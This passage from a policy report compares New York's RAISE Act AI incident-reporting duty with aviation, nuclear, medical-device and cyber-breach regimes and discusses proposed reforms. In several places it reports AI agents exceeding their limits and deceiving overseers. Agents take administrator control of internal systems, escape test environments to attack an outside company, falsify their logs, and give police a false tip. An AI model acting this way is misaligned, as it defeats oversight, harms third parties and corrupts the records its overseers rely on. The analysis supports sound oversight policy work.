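The stamped strip is the pilot's proof of filing. According to AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report*, an earlier version of the policy counted the 10 days strictly from the flight, which was hard on pilots who learned of their mistake later.

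This safe harbour works because the pilot can't be sure that nobody else noticed. Filing a report takes half an hour and removes the penalty the pilot could otherwise face if the controller reported the incident. A developer that reports to New York gets no such protection.

The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. Filing with NASA also doesn't replace any report the law requires.

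### Nuclear plants

Nuclear operators report directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and regulates them. They first notify the NRC by telephone, then explain the event in a later report. The deadlines below come from eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and *Licensee event report system*, as both stood in July 2026.

| Deadline | Examples of what the operator must report |
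|---|---|
| 1 hour | It declares an emergency, or departs from the operating limits in its licence to protect the public |
| 4 hours | Those limits force it to shut the reactor down; emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have; it plans a press release about a safety event |
| 8 hours | A safety barrier is in seriously bad condition; a fault could have stopped the plant from shutting down safely or removing heat; the control room loses many of its instruments |
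| 60 days | Written report on most of these events, with causes and remedies |

Many of these triggers require no injury or release of radiation. The words "should have" and "could have prevented" extend reporting to events in which a safety system would have failed if the plant had needed it. The rules also exclude trivial events, such as a safety system starting up as part of a planned test and, usually, the failure of a single component whose backup was working.

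The press release rule is simple and would suit AI. It also applies when the operator has told another government agency about a safety event, or is about to. Under a similar rule in New York, Anthropic would have had to tell DIGIT about its model's false murder tip as soon as it told the Philadelphia police, without anyone having to decide whom the model had deceived.

During an event, the operator must keep the NRC informed of anything that gets worse, what it has tried, and any plant behaviour it doesn't understand. The written report that follows must explain the cause of each failure or human error, if known. It must also cover how staff discovered the problem, which backups were available, what the operator will do to prevent a repeat, and any known similar events at the same plant.

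On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Under rules like these, OpenAI would have had to telephone the regulator within eight hours and send a written report by 3 September. The written report would have had to mention the unauthorised messages that an internal team saw in May, which a three-sentence report under the RAISE Act could leave out.

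The NRC publishes these reports and names the plant. It also keeps a separate public list, *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, of reports that involve dangerous manufacturing defects, so that other plants with the same part can check theirs. Some details may soon change, because the NRC (2026) is reviewing all its regulations and plans to propose new ones.

### Medical devices and hospitals

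The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the maker of a medical device 30 calendar days to report that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. If the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, it has five working days. It must also send the FDA important information it learns later, while the RAISE Act leaves such updates optional.

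The malfunction rule covers near misses, which New York's definition leaves out. If an infusion pump fails to respond to a stop command, its maker will often have to report the malfunction even if a nurse unplugs the pump in time. The developer of a warehouse agent that fails in the same way does not have to report it under New York's definition if a worker jumps clear.

FDA rules also state that a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. The RAISE Act has no such provision.

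Hospitals must report deaths involving a medical device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. Their duties to report other harms, such as a wrong dose or an operation on the wrong patient, vary by state, and much of the reporting is voluntary. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) concluded that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

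Studies that check reports against independent records suggest that many incidents in medicine go unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in hospital. Doctors reviewed a sample of patients' medical records to find the harm, and investigators then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported it. Staff often hadn't recognised the event as something to report. In 1986, before the law required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, Congress's auditors found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA.

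Mandatory reporting does seem to matter for medical devices. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite found that manufacturers, which are required to report, submitted about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. That share doesn't show that manufacturers report everything.

Fear of lawsuits also seems to discourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court, though they may not act as they predicted.

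These studies show the value of an independent count of incidents, which New York will not have. None of them shows whether reporting makes patients safer.

### Denmark's two experiments

Danish aviation provides better evidence on confidentiality because the country changed its rules in both directions within a few years. In 1997 the aviation authority had to release the contents of incident reports under the freedom of information law. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors.

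The Danish parliament changed the law in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says the new law made it illegal not to report, barred the authority from disclosing reports, and barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. GAIN Working Group E, which studied how to encourage aviation staff to report mistakes, adds that the immunity applied only to people who reported within 72 hours. The immunity didn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to drugs or alcohol.

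Air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it. Reports by pilots and others on flight operations rose by more than 75%.

Before the change, Danish controllers reported 15 cases of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow. In the year after, they reported between 40 and 50. The actual number of cases is very unlikely to have tripled in one year, so controllers had probably been leaving most of them unreported. If there were 45 cases in each year, controllers had been reporting a third of them.

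It is harder to say which part of the reform was responsible, because the new law combined a duty to report, a promise of secrecy and immunity. The air traffic service also introduced electronic forms, briefed its controllers at length and hired investigators who replied to everyone who filed. The fall after 1997 is better evidence for the effect of confidentiality alone, since disclosure seems to have been the main change, but it comes from one small country with no comparison group. Dekker and Laursen write that elsewhere, too, reports rise when a system becomes confidential and can stop almost completely when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who filed them.

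Some evidence suggests that the Danish reports made flying safer. They revealed a problem with private aircraft straying onto runways, and the authority ran a campaign about it in autumn 2002. Reports of these incidents rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The early rise may have happened only because the campaign reminded pilots to report. The later fall is encouraging, especially as the total number of reports held steady at around 3,700 a year. But the problem was largely confined to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, so a change in training there could have had the same effect.

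### Why report counts are a poor measure of safety

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month when it started and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. This is good evidence that people trust the system, but not that it has made flying safer. The yearly total fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, not because pilots had lost trust in NASA.

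The number of alerts is somewhat more informative, because an alert means an analyst found a hazard worth passing on. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts, or roughly one for every 250 reports. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Accident totals don't establish whether incident reporting makes flying safer either. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 12 fatal airliner accidents in 2025, down from 15 in 2024, but deaths rose from 271 to 453. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance. Flying has become far safer over several decades, but engines, navigation and training have also improved, so it would be difficult to separate out the effect of the reports.

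Serious AI incidents, at least as New York defines them, will probably be even rarer. If DIGIT receives no reports in 2027, developers may have had a safe year, missed incidents, or chosen not to report them. A better test would be whether a report led someone to fix a problem they wouldn't otherwise have known about.

### How New York's duty compares

The table compares the RAISE Act with the four main American systems on most of Wei and Heim's features, and adds a row on the consequences of not reporting.

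| | RAISE Act | NTSB | NASA | NRC | FDA, for device makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer | Death, serious injury, substantial damage or a listed incident | Anything that seems unsafe | Listed plant events | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Yes, if listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
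| Recipient | DIGIT, part of a financial regulator | Investigator with no regulatory power | Neutral agency | Regulator | Regulator |
| Protection for the reporter | Confidentiality | Little | Anonymity and relief from penalties | Little | Report isn't necessarily an admission |
| Follow-up | None required | Evidence preserved, investigation | Alerts to those who can act | Updates, then causes within 60 days | Later information required |
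| Publication | Anonymised summary for state leaders from 2028 | Findings | Anonymised database | Reports naming the plant | Public database |
| Cost of silence | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only | Civil penalty | Loss of the relief | Fines, orders or loss of licence | Fines, seizure or court orders |

New York's system is unusual in requiring reports of only a narrow set of incidents and keeping those reports highly secret. The NRC and the FDA offer companies little protection but publish a great deal. NASA carefully protects people who file reports, and in return receives a huge number of reports about minor events, which it shares in anonymous form.

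The narrow trigger is probably the greater loss. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a rule that required an injury would miss about four in five of them. There is no particular reason to expect the same pattern, but the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 aren't known to have injured anyone.

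Wei and Heim found that companies usually send compulsory reports to regulators, so DIGIT is a normal recipient. But they warn that a regulator may not want to encourage reports that could make its own oversight look bad. DIGIT would have to tell legislators about incidents at the companies that it oversees and that fund it. An investigator like the NTSB has less reason to discourage reports, because it doesn't regulate the companies it investigates.

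### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear plant's licence specifies how it may operate, so the NRC can require a report whenever the plant goes outside those limits. The NRC also keeps inspectors at each plant, who might notice an event that the operator hid. Frontier developers have no such licence, and DIGIT has no inspectors inside their laboratories. The closest equivalent to a licence is the safety framework that each large developer writes for itself, as strictly or vaguely as it likes.

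NASA can keep pilots' incident reports anonymous because there are many thousands of airline pilots. If one reports a confusing runway sign, nobody can tell which pilot it was. There are too few frontier developers for anonymity to work the same way, so nuclear power is a better model. The United States has fewer than 100 working reactors, and their operators must report incidents to keep their licences, so the NRC gets detailed reports without hiding the operators' names.

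Physical accidents are also easier to detect and reconstruct than AI incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike usually leaves a dent or feathers, while an AI agent may leave only logs, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. Aviation's duty to preserve evidence, which resembles a rule in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, would therefore be at least as useful for frontier models.

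An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so finding missing bolts on one aircraft gives every other operator a reason to check. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, and OpenAI stopped using its research model 12 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A finding about that model's behavior may have little lasting value. But knowing how the agents got out would help other companies that run hacking tests in sealed environments with stored credentials and automatic scorers, because they will go on running such tests with new models.

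It is often hard to agree on what counts as an AI failure, and older industries show that companies can take advantage of a vague definition. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that a problem was a defect or that it affected safety. According to Wei and Heim, one of them later recalled its vehicles over the exact problem the regulator had identified. AI developers could similarly deny that an incident was a "loss of control", because that term is also vague.

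Aviation and nuclear power avoid much of this by listing reportable events instead of defining danger in general. The NTSB's list, for example, includes fires, failed displays and landings in the wrong place. Of everything the older industries have tried, this seems the easiest to transfer to AI. Regulators could require a report when someone copies a model's weights, an agent obtains administrator rights that nobody gave it, or a monitoring tool stops recording while an agent is running, without first settling what control or deception means. The list would need revising often and would miss new kinds of failure, so it would work better alongside a general definition than in place of one.

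The evidence on safe harbours transfers less well to AI companies, because most of it concerns individuals. Danish air traffic controllers feared discipline, and American pilots fear losing their certificates. A company fears fines, but it also fears lawsuits and the reactions of competitors and investors, and a regulator can promise only not to fine it. NASA also runs a railway version of its aviation reporting system, which is the best test of whether companies will volunteer. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

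Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to report voluntarily. They compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no unions like those that help run some FAA programmes. A voluntary system for their employees looks more promising, particularly if the reports went to a body with no power to punish anyone.

For companies, the more relevant model is Denmark's, which made reporting compulsory and protected people who complied. Such a law punishes failure to report more reliably than it punishes mistakes. GAIN Working Group E describes similar arrangements in New Zealand and Britain. New Zealand required reports of serious incidents but generally couldn't use them to prosecute. Britain's regulator promised not to take legal action over inadvertent breaches that it learned of only through a report, unless they involved gross negligence.

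New York couldn't just copy this protection, though. The American and Danish safe harbours both exclude accidents, on the view that someone should be held accountable when people are badly hurt. Under New York's definition of a safety incident, a safe harbour with the same exclusion would cover little except deception, unless the state also required reports of near misses.

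## Breach notification in cybersecurity and data protection

The rules closest in form to the RAISE Act deal with hacked computers and stolen data. They give a company a few days to report a failure it discovered itself, and most let a regulator fine the company for not reporting. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has had such a rule for banks and insurers since 2017.

### DFS's rule for banks and insurers

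Part 500 of Title 23 of New York's regulations covers anyone who needs a licence or similar authorisation under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. Under DFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), a company must notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that a "cybersecurity incident" has occurred at the company, an affiliate or an outside supplier. The definition starts from any attempt, successful or not, to break into, disrupt or misuse an information system. The attempt becomes reportable if it meets one of three tests:

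- it affects the company and obliges it to notify another government body or supervisor;
- it is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the company's normal operations;
- it puts ransomware into a material part of the company's systems.

None of these tests requires an injury. The first works like the nuclear regulator's rule about notifying other agencies, and the company doesn't have to judge how serious the event was. The second depends on likely harm, so a company can't wait to see whether harm occurs.

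Even a failed attack can be reportable. In about early 2024, DFS told companies in its online *Cybersecurity Resource Center* that they need not report most failed attacks, but that it wanted to hear about serious ones, such as one that took up an exceptional amount of senior staff's time. It added that it didn't intend to penalise good-faith judgments about which attacks were serious. DIGIT could publish similar guidance for AI developers, but it couldn't give the same assurance about penalties, because the attorney general brings lawsuits under the RAISE Act and DIGIT can't bind her.

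Part 500 may also fill a gap in the RAISE Act. If an AI agent working for a bank falsifies the bank's logs, the agent's developer usually has nothing to report, because the model deceived a customer rather than the developer. The bank might have to tell DFS, though, if the agent misused the bank's systems in a way likely to do material harm. It is unclear whether Part 500 covers misuse by an agent that the bank installed itself, since the drafters were presumably thinking of human hackers.

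After the first notice, a company must give DFS any information the department requests and report material changes and new facts. Part 500 also requires a company that makes an extortion payment to tell DFS within 24 hours. Within 30 days, the company must explain why it had to pay, what alternatives it considered and how it checked that the payment was legal. The RAISE Act has no similar rule. If thieves copied a model's weights and the developer paid the thieves not to publish them, DIGIT might never learn of the theft or the payment unless someone was injured.

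### Three companies that reported late or not at all

In 2019 a hacker used a phishing email to get into an employee's mailbox at Residential Mortgage Services, a lender. The company blocked the hacker's access and did nothing more, according to Crowell's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*. It told nobody about the attack, and in 2020 it certified that it had complied with Part 500 throughout 2019. DFS learned of the attack only when it examined the company. The lender paid $1.5 million in 2021 for violations that included failing to report the attack, according to Jones Day's *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order* (2021).

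Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, discovered a breach in November 2021 and reported it in April 2022. It had also wrongly certified its compliance every year from 2018 to 2022, according to Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*. National Law Review adds that the company had no adequate data retention policy and let staff log in remotely without multi-factor authentication. The case was mostly about poor security, with late notice only one part of it, and Healthplex agreed to pay $2 million and hire an independent auditor.

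The case against Delta Dental, an insurer, was mostly about reporting. Hackers had exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a widely used file-transfer program. The insurer knew of the incident in June 2023 and determined in July that it affected consumers' data, but didn't tell DFS until 15 December, according to Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS*. The law firm Pillsbury lists four violations, three of which concerned reporting: Delta Dental gave notice late, and it lacked a written policy and a written plan that dealt properly with the duty to report. The fourth was failing to dispose of old data. Delta Dental can't claim a tax deduction for the penalty, according to WilmerHale's *Incident Response and Data Retention Protocols at Center of NYDFS Enforcement Action* (2026).

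None of the three settlements sets a separate penalty for failing to report. If DFS gave Delta Dental's four violations equal weight, which it may not have done, the three reporting failures account for about $1.7 million. The RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could therefore owe less for hiding a loss of control that killed someone than the $1.5 million Residential Mortgage Services paid after hiding a phishing attack. This comparison is a little unfair to the Act, because the lender's payment covered several failures, and a developer can also owe more for several violations.

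DFS also has more freedom in setting the amount of a penalty. Under Part 500, a material failure to comply for any 24-hour period is a violation, so a five-month delay could count as about 150 violations. The regulation lists 15 factors for DFS to weigh, including good faith, cooperation, harm to consumers and the company's finances. Section 1427 of the RAISE Act mentions only severity. A judge hearing the first case under the Act might well borrow from DFS's list.

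The way DFS discovered the lender's breach matters more for DIGIT than the size of the penalty. DFS routinely examines the companies it licenses, and without an examination the lender would probably have paid nothing. DIGIT has no power to examine developers.

### When does a company know?

Part 500's deadline runs from the company's own determination, one of the two starting points in the RAISE Act. Read literally, this means a company could avoid the deadline by not investigating. Residential Mortgage Services hardly investigated, and DFS still found that it had broken the 72-hour rule. This supports the stricter reading of the RAISE Act, under which a developer can't delay its deadline by putting off a decision. But the lender settled, so no court ruled on the point.

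The law firms WilmerHale and Hunton both describe DFS's deadline as 72 hours from discovery, although the regulation refers to a determination. New York's legislature avoided this difficulty in a similar law for school districts. Districts must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred, according to NYSSBA's *New state reporting requirements on cybersecurity incidents in effect* (2025).

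Under Article 33 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must notify its data protection regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. European regulators treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation to establish this. A company that reports late must explain why. The maximum fine for violating Article 33 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

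The Irish regulator's decision against Twitter in December 2020 shows how a dispute can arise over when a company became aware of a breach. In late December 2018 someone reported a bug in Twitter's Android app that had made some users' protected posts public. On 3 January 2019 lawyers at the American parent company recognised that this could be a reportable breach. But staff forgot to add the data protection officer, who heard only on 7 January, to the internal ticket. Twitter's Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users' data, notified the regulator the next day.

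The subsidiary argued that it became aware of the breach on 7 January, which would have meant its notice was on time. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, so the notice was about two days late. It fined the company €450,000 for the delay and for documenting the breach badly.

Twitter lost the argument because it couldn't use its own slow internal communication as an excuse, even though it hadn't hidden anything. A similar dispute seems quite likely under the RAISE Act, which doesn't specify whose knowledge at a company counts. An Irish decision about a different law wouldn't bind DIGIT, but DIGIT would find the reasoning useful.

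### The federal infrastructure and securities rules

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it has not yet produced any compulsory reports. The duty to report depends on a rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which proposed one in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork.

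Once the rule takes effect, the organisations it covers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe it occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. If the rule covers the blood-test company that a laboratory's AI agent broke into, the federal government may learn of an AI incident from the victim even if the developer does not report it.

New York, by contrast, started its reporting duty before DIGIT had written any detailed rules. That is hard on developers, but waiting for rules can take a long time, as it has under CIRCIA.

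CIRCIA also offers companies much more protection than the RAISE Act does. Regulators can't take enforcement action based solely on information from a company's report to CISA, and the report can't be used as evidence in court. Congress gave CISA weak powers to make companies report. CISA can subpoena a company that it suspects of not reporting, and the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but the law sets no fixed fine for missing the deadline.

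The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies, which include the owners of some AI laboratories, to publicly disclose material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material if it would be important to a reasonable investor. A company must disclose the incident within four business days of determining that it is material, and must make that determination "without unreasonable delay", so it can't gain time by putting off the decision. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

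In April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind the rule, or else to narrow it and add a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, according to the law blog Free Writings. Publishing an incident while it is still going on can help the attackers. In 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims hadn't disclosed the gang's attack, apparently to pressure the company to pay. Reports to DIGIT avoid this problem because they are confidential.

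| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Optional |
| DFS, Part 500 | A determination | 72 hours | Required |
| GDPR | Awareness | 72 hours | Required if the first notice was incomplete |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Required |
| SEC | A determination that the incident is material | Four business days | Required if the first filing lacked important facts |

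Every other rule in the table requires the company to add missing details to an incomplete first report later. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT may receive only what the developer knew by the third day.

### Uber's security chief

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had copied its data, which turned out to cover 57 million passengers and drivers, and demanded money. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive, and in 2018 it paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

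Breach notification laws helped the states win that settlement, but Sullivan was convicted under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to its lawyers ten days before he learned of the new one. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious federal crime and actively concealing it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

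The RAISE Act doesn't create any crimes either, so prosecutors would need general laws like these to charge someone at an AI company. An executive who hid an incident from a federal agency that was already investigating the company could face an obstruction charge. Misprision would be harder to prove for many AI incidents, because it requires an underlying felony. Uber's hackers had committed one, but if an AI agent breaks into a network on its own, perhaps nobody had the criminal intent that a felony usually requires.

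If no agency had been investigating Uber when Sullivan hid the breach, prosecutors could not have charged him with obstruction either. Personal liability therefore deters concealment at companies already under federal investigation, but much less at others.

### Did breach notification laws reduce harm?

California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and every other state eventually passed one. Most of these laws require companies to tell the people whose data they have lost. Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare identity theft in states that already had a law and states that didn't.

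*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated the effect of state disclosure laws using reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. After controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes, it found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft, with data only up to 2006, put the effect at just under 2%, so the estimate is not very stable. The true effect may be larger, because a national company that had to notify customers in California would often notify those in other states too, including states with no law.

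The evidence on security practice is weaker. In 2007 researchers at Berkeley's law school published interviews with a small group of chief security officers, who said the laws had raised awareness of security in their companies and encouraged encryption. The encryption is unsurprising, since most of the laws don't require notice if the lost data was encrypted. But *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found no fall in publicised data losses among American hospitals that used encryption, and cases involving dishonest staff or lost equipment rose. Companies may have adopted the encryption that the laws rewarded without becoming much safer.

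Even a 6% reduction would justify a law that costs little, but it isn't a good guide to what the RAISE Act will achieve. Breach notification laws work largely because the public learns about breaches. People who are notified can freeze their credit, and a company that has had to notify a million people has a strong reason to avoid doing it again. DIGIT's reports are confidential, so neither effect applies. The notices DFS receives under Part 500 are a closer comparison, but nobody seems to have measured whether they made banks safer.

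### Too many reports or too few

Short deadlines and uncertain definitions can lead companies to report too much. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, Britain's data protection regulator said it was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach reporting line. In around a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. The regulator also complained that some reports were incomplete. American companies also over-reported under the SEC's rule, using the part of the form meant for material incidents to disclose ones they hadn't found to be material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to use a different part of the form.

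Developers will have the same incentive under the RAISE Act, because an honest mistake about whether an event qualifies doesn't excuse a missing report. This seems a minor problem for DIGIT. There are so few frontier developers that DIGIT could manage even one precautionary report a month from each, and it might learn more from these than from the strictly required reports.

Missing reports are harder to count, but the FBI could estimate them for Hive, a ransomware gang, because it spent about seven months inside the gang's network from July 2022 and could see whom the gang had attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Many had no legal duty to tell the FBI, so a mandatory system should get a larger share of attacks reported. But victims would almost certainly notice that their computers were locked, which suggests that most of them knew about the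 attack and chose not to report it. An AI laboratory may also fail to report an incident because it doesn't know about it, for example if its agent fakes the logs.

Regulated companies complain most often about duplicate filings. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a single incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting CIRCIA's final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single place to file reports under several EU laws. It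 also proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches.

DFS deliberately requires some duplicate notices. When a supplier suffers a breach, it often notifies regulators on behalf of its customers, which can replace hundreds of separate notices about one incident (Troutman, 2022). DFS still requires each affected bank or insurer to file its own notice if it has to notify any other government body. DFS says these notices help it identify attackers' techniques and warn the industry sooner. The RAISE Act requires only developers to report, so if an AI agent disrupted 300 banks, DIGIT would receive one report. The banks might have to send DFS another 300 under Part 500, but DIGIT would learn how far the damage had spread only if its DFS colleagues passed those notices on.

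## Changes proposed to the trigger, the protections and the penalties

State legislators proposed a major expansion of the RAISE Act in October 2026, about two months before its reporting duty was due to start. OpenAI, researchers and members of Congress have suggested other changes to AI incident reporting. Anyone redrafting New York's reporting duty has to choose which events count, how far to protect a company that reports one, and how heavily to penalize a company that doesn't. These choices affect one another, because a wider trigger brings in more events that hurt nobody, and the state gives up less by protecting reports of those events than by protecting reports of deaths.

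### Stolen weights without an injury

The simplest change would be to follow the FRONTIER Act in Congress and delete the words that require the theft of a model's weights to result in death or bodily injury. The rule would then cover more thefts and be easier to apply.

If the injury requirement were deleted with no other change, the clause's coverage of unauthorised access would include an engineer who opened a file a few days after her permission expired. A better draft would require a report when someone copies or alters the weights without permission, or gains access from outside the company. It should exclude models whose weights the developer has already published, since anyone can obtain those.

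The first report of a theft should be short, since a developer might reasonably object to putting a record of its weak points in a small state office that hackers could attack. DIGIT needs to know within three days that a stranger has a copy of the model, but it can wait to learn how the thief got in.

### Loss of control without an injury

Deleting the injury requirement is riskier for loss of control, because it would leave companies with an undefined phrase. New York could borrow the federal term "control incident", but that term depends on whether an agent's actions were "significant", which lawyers could also dispute. A list of specific events, like the one in aviation rules, would be clearer.

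OpenAI suggested a different test on 21 August, when it asked California to amend SB 53, a month after disclosing its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. No other major laboratory had asked for changes to the law, which OpenAI had once lobbied against.

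OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the takeover of OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, which involved no third party. It also wouldn't cover a warehouse robot breaking a worker's arm. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements to stop models circumventing a developer's internal controls. Those might make another takeover less likely, but they wouldn't require the developer to report one to the state.

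One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI may partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that its request could also protect its lead by hindering competitors. The request could reassure regulators and investors too. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the same article, said that competitors may lack the resources to absorb the costs. OpenAI says that tighter security for its own training and testing has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

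The suspicion seems reasonable about monitoring, because watching every training run takes staff and computing power. It is a much weaker objection to a wider reporting trigger, because a start-up can write a three-sentence report about as easily as OpenAI can. New York could therefore widen the trigger for everyone and require only the larger developers to monitor their training runs, but it would then miss some incidents at start-ups that weren't looking for them.

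Whatever OpenAI's motives, its request to cover models in training is worth copying because it would settle whether New York's reporting duty covers a model that hasn't yet passed the compute threshold.

### Near misses

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, goes further than OpenAI. According to Hoefer, its 2026 paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending the reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports.

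The main argument for including near misses is that serious incidents may be so rare that DIGIT learns of only two or three a year, too few to show a pattern. Suppose agents at one laboratory get out of their test environments 40 times in a quarter but never reach the internet. In 38 cases a monitor cuts them off automatically. In the other two the monitor has crashed, and an engineer happens to notice and stops them. The present Act wouldn't require the laboratory to report any of this, but other laboratories that use the same monitor would want to know about those two cases.

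The usual objection to including near misses is that the office would get too many reports, but this is a reason to give them a separate, slower channel rather than to leave them out. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as interchangeable, because the result may be too broad to act on. A near miss is useful mainly for learning, while a stolen model may need somebody to act the same day. If both arrive in one inbox with one deadline, staff could overlook the theft.

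A redraft would also have to define how close an event must come to an incident to count as a near miss. The federal test, a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, requires a prediction. An easier test is whether at least one safeguard failed. Under that test, there is nothing to report if an agent asks for a password and the system refuses, because the safeguard worked. An agent that finds the password in a shared file and is kept out only by a second check would count as a near miss.

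### What DIGIT could do without a new law

DIGIT could make some of these changes without the legislature. Section 1429 lets it add reporting requirements, and the list of examples in the New York State Senate's text is expressly not exhaustive. DIGIT could define the Act's vague terms, require follow-up reports and have developers send it their safety frameworks. On a natural reading, it could also ask for reports of near misses and of thefts that have hurt nobody.

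The last of these has three legal difficulties. A regulation can't rewrite the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's courts have also struck down rules in which an agency made a policy choice that belonged to legislators, as the state's highest court did in 2014 with New York City's limit on large sugary drinks. Finally, a developer could argue that the legislature considered a wider trigger in 2025 and replaced it, so DIGIT may not bring it back.

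The penalties also might not apply to a report that only a regulation requires, because section 1427 covers only reports and documents that the Act itself requires.

The third difficulty is that near-miss reports might not be confidential. The exemption from public records requests covers reports that developers file under section 1422, and might not cover near-miss reports filed under a new rule. New York's general exceptions for trade secrets and for information that could endanger computer security would protect some of the contents, but a company's lawyers wouldn't want to depend on them.

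DIGIT could avoid most of these problems by using the quarterly summaries of internal risk that large developers must already send. It could require each summary to list the safeguards that failed during the quarter. This rule would only fill in the details of an existing duty, and the Act already requires DIGIT to handle the summaries confidentially. The rule would not cover smaller developers or models that only customers use, but it is the best option available in January.

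### RAISE Act 2.0

The October proposal is Senate Bill S10731. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright, call it the RAISE Act 2.0. The bill would make DIGIT much more like a conventional regulator.

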